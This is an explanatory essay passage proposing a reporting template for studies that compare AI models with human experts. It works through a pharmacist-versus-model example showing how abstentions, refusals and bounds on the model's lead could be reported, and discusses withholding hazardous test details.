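1. The rules, and the date the researchers fixed them. The rules should settle what counts as an abstention, whether to ask a refused question again, which questions to exclude and which score is the main one. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the answers can often find a score that favors the side they prefer. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether they registered their interpretation of the results in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Researchers could still change a rule later, as long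 as they say so.

2. The exact instructions for each side, including any penalty for wrong answers, the time limit and the tools allowed. These should be the same for both sides, and any differences should be listed. A summary isn't enough, because small changes in wording can alter how often a model abstains, as Moon found.

3. The number of right, wrong and unanswered questions on each side. With these counts, readers can work out most of the other scores themselves, as they can for the study of pelvic masses but not for the comparison of ChatGPT with Berlin medical students.

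4. The causes of the unanswered questions, counted separately for each side, with zeros where there were none. Readers need the causes to judge how much the gaps reveal about ability. Researchers should also say how they identified refusals.

5. Overall accuracy, selective accuracy and coverage, reported together. Either accuracy figure can mislead on its own, and coverage helps readers see why the two differ.

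6. The lowest and highest possible difference between the two sides. Counting every unanswered question as an error, as in intention to diagnose, doesn't give the smallest possible lead, because it lowers both sides' scores. To find that lead, researchers have to count the leader's unanswered questions as wrong and the other side's as right.

7. The results on questions that both sides answered, with a table showing how often both were right, both were wrong or only one was right. These results should accompany the others, not replace them, because the shared questions are often easier than the full test.

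### The template filled in

Suppose ten pharmacists each take a test of 100 short-answer questions about drug interactions. A model takes the same test ten times, and the researchers pair each run with one pharmacist. This gives 1,000 pairs of results.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Model unanswered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist right | 500 | 60 | 60 | 620 |
| Pharmacist wrong | 90 | 40 | 10 | 140 |
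| Pharmacist unanswered | 130 | 80 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 720 | 180 | 100 | 1,000 |

Every score in the completed template comes from this table. Only the causes of the gaps need separate records.

| | Pharmacists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed | One month before testing | One month before testing |
| Instructions | Right +1, wrong −1, blank 0; no internet; three hours | Same, but no time limit |
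| Right, wrong, unanswered | 620, 140, 240 | 720, 180, 100 |
| Unanswered: said "I don't know" | 200 | 30 |
| Unanswered: ran out of time | 25 | 0 |
| Unanswered: safety refusal | 0 | 45 |
| Unanswered: blocked by a filter | 0 | 15 |
| Unanswered: blank or unreadable | 15 | 10 |
| Coverage | 76% | 90% |
| Selective accuracy | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Score under the announced rule, per 100 questions | 48 | 54 |
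| Accuracy on the 690 pairs that both answered | 81.2% | 85.5% |
| Model's lead in overall accuracy, lowest to highest possible | | −14 to +20 points |

The model leads by 10 points on overall accuracy, 6 under the announced rule and about 4 on the shared questions, but trails by nearly 2 points on selective accuracy. Without a main score fixed in advance, the researchers could have reported a win for either side.

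Two extreme assumptions set the bounds on the lead. If the pharmacists had got all 240 of their unanswered questions right and the model had got none of its 100 right, the pharmacists would win by 860 to 720. In the opposite case, the model would win by 820 to 620. The range is 34 percentage points wide, the sum of the two sides' unanswered shares (24% and 10%).

The researchers can use the list of causes to narrow this range. Of the 340 gaps, 230 are "I don't know" answers, and the researchers can ask for a best guess on each. Suppose the pharmacists get 60 of their 200 guesses right and the model gets 9 of its 30 right. The pharmacists would then have between 680 and 720 right answers, depending on their 40 remaining gaps, and the model between 729 and 799. The model's lead would be between 0.9 and 11.9 points, so it would be ahead of these ten pharmacists whatever the remaining answers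 were.

### Small groups of people

Ten pharmacists give only a rough estimate of how pharmacists in general would score. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, a 95% confidence interval for their average would extend about 6 points in each direction. With five pharmacists it would extend about 10. A minimum lead of 0.9 points is therefore weak evidence that the model would beat another group of pharmacists.

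The confidence interval and the worst-case bounds measure different kinds of uncertainty. Testing more people narrows the interval, but the bounds stay the same if they skip questions at the same rate. Asking for best guesses narrows the bounds and leaves the interval about as wide as before. Reporting only one makes the result look more certain than it is.

In a small group, one person can also leave many of the blanks. A pharmacist who left 80 of the 100 questions blank would account for a third of the 240 blanks. Researchers can show this without identifying anyone by reporting the lowest and highest number of blanks per person.

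### More work for authors

Researchers in medical AI already have many reporting checklists. A study comparing a chatbot's diagnoses with doctors' might fall under both STARD-AI, which has 40 numbered items, and CHART, which has 39 subitems. Kocak (2026) describes another, REFINE, which has 44 items and covers medical research on language models. Adding seven more lines might only make researchers less careful with the rest.

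Most of the template takes little extra work if researchers save each answer, because software can produce the table of pairs and the scores. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Sorting the gaps by cause and collecting best guesses would take longer. A team short of time could skip the best guesses and publish the wider bounds.

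The template is also harder to fill in carelessly than a checklist that asks for page references, because authors have to count the indeterminate results to complete it. In the completed copy of the STARD-AI checklist mentioned earlier, the entry for indeterminate results refers readers to two paragraphs on collecting and labeling data, and the entries for the study's registration and protocol are blank.

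### Results too dangerous to publish

Some details of tests on biological or chemical weapons shouldn't be public. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave these out of the report if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body.

Publishing the totals in the template is rarely dangerous. An attacker learns little from knowing that a model refused 45 of 1,000 questions. A list of which questions it refused and which it answered better than experts could be more useful, because it might show where the safeguards are weak. Developers could therefore publish the totals and give the question-by-question results to the institute.

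The institute's statement should confirm specific results, such as the number of refusals and the bounds on the model's lead. A statement that the tests took place and seemed reasonable would not help readers decide whether the model outperformed the experts. Even a specific statement has a weakness, because readers must trust an institute that may depend on the developer for access to its models, but it is still better than the developer's word alone.

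### One number will be quoted anyway

Most people who hear about a comparison will never see the table. They will read only that a model scored 72% and pharmacists 62%. Extra measures are easy to ignore, even for the researchers who collected them. The abstract of the TruthfulQA paper, for example, gives only the truthfulness scores.

If researchers want one number to represent the result, they should choose it before the test. The best choice is usually the score under the announced rule, because both sides were told to aim for it. In the example, the headline would be 54 to 48. If nobody announced a rule, overall accuracy is easier to interpret than selective accuracy, but only when reported with coverage.

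Journals could also require authors to report the range of possible differences in the abstract, where reporters are most likely to see it. The two radiology audits give some reason to think this would work. All 180 studies had a structured abstract, as STARD requires, although only 28 explained what the authors did with indeterminate results.
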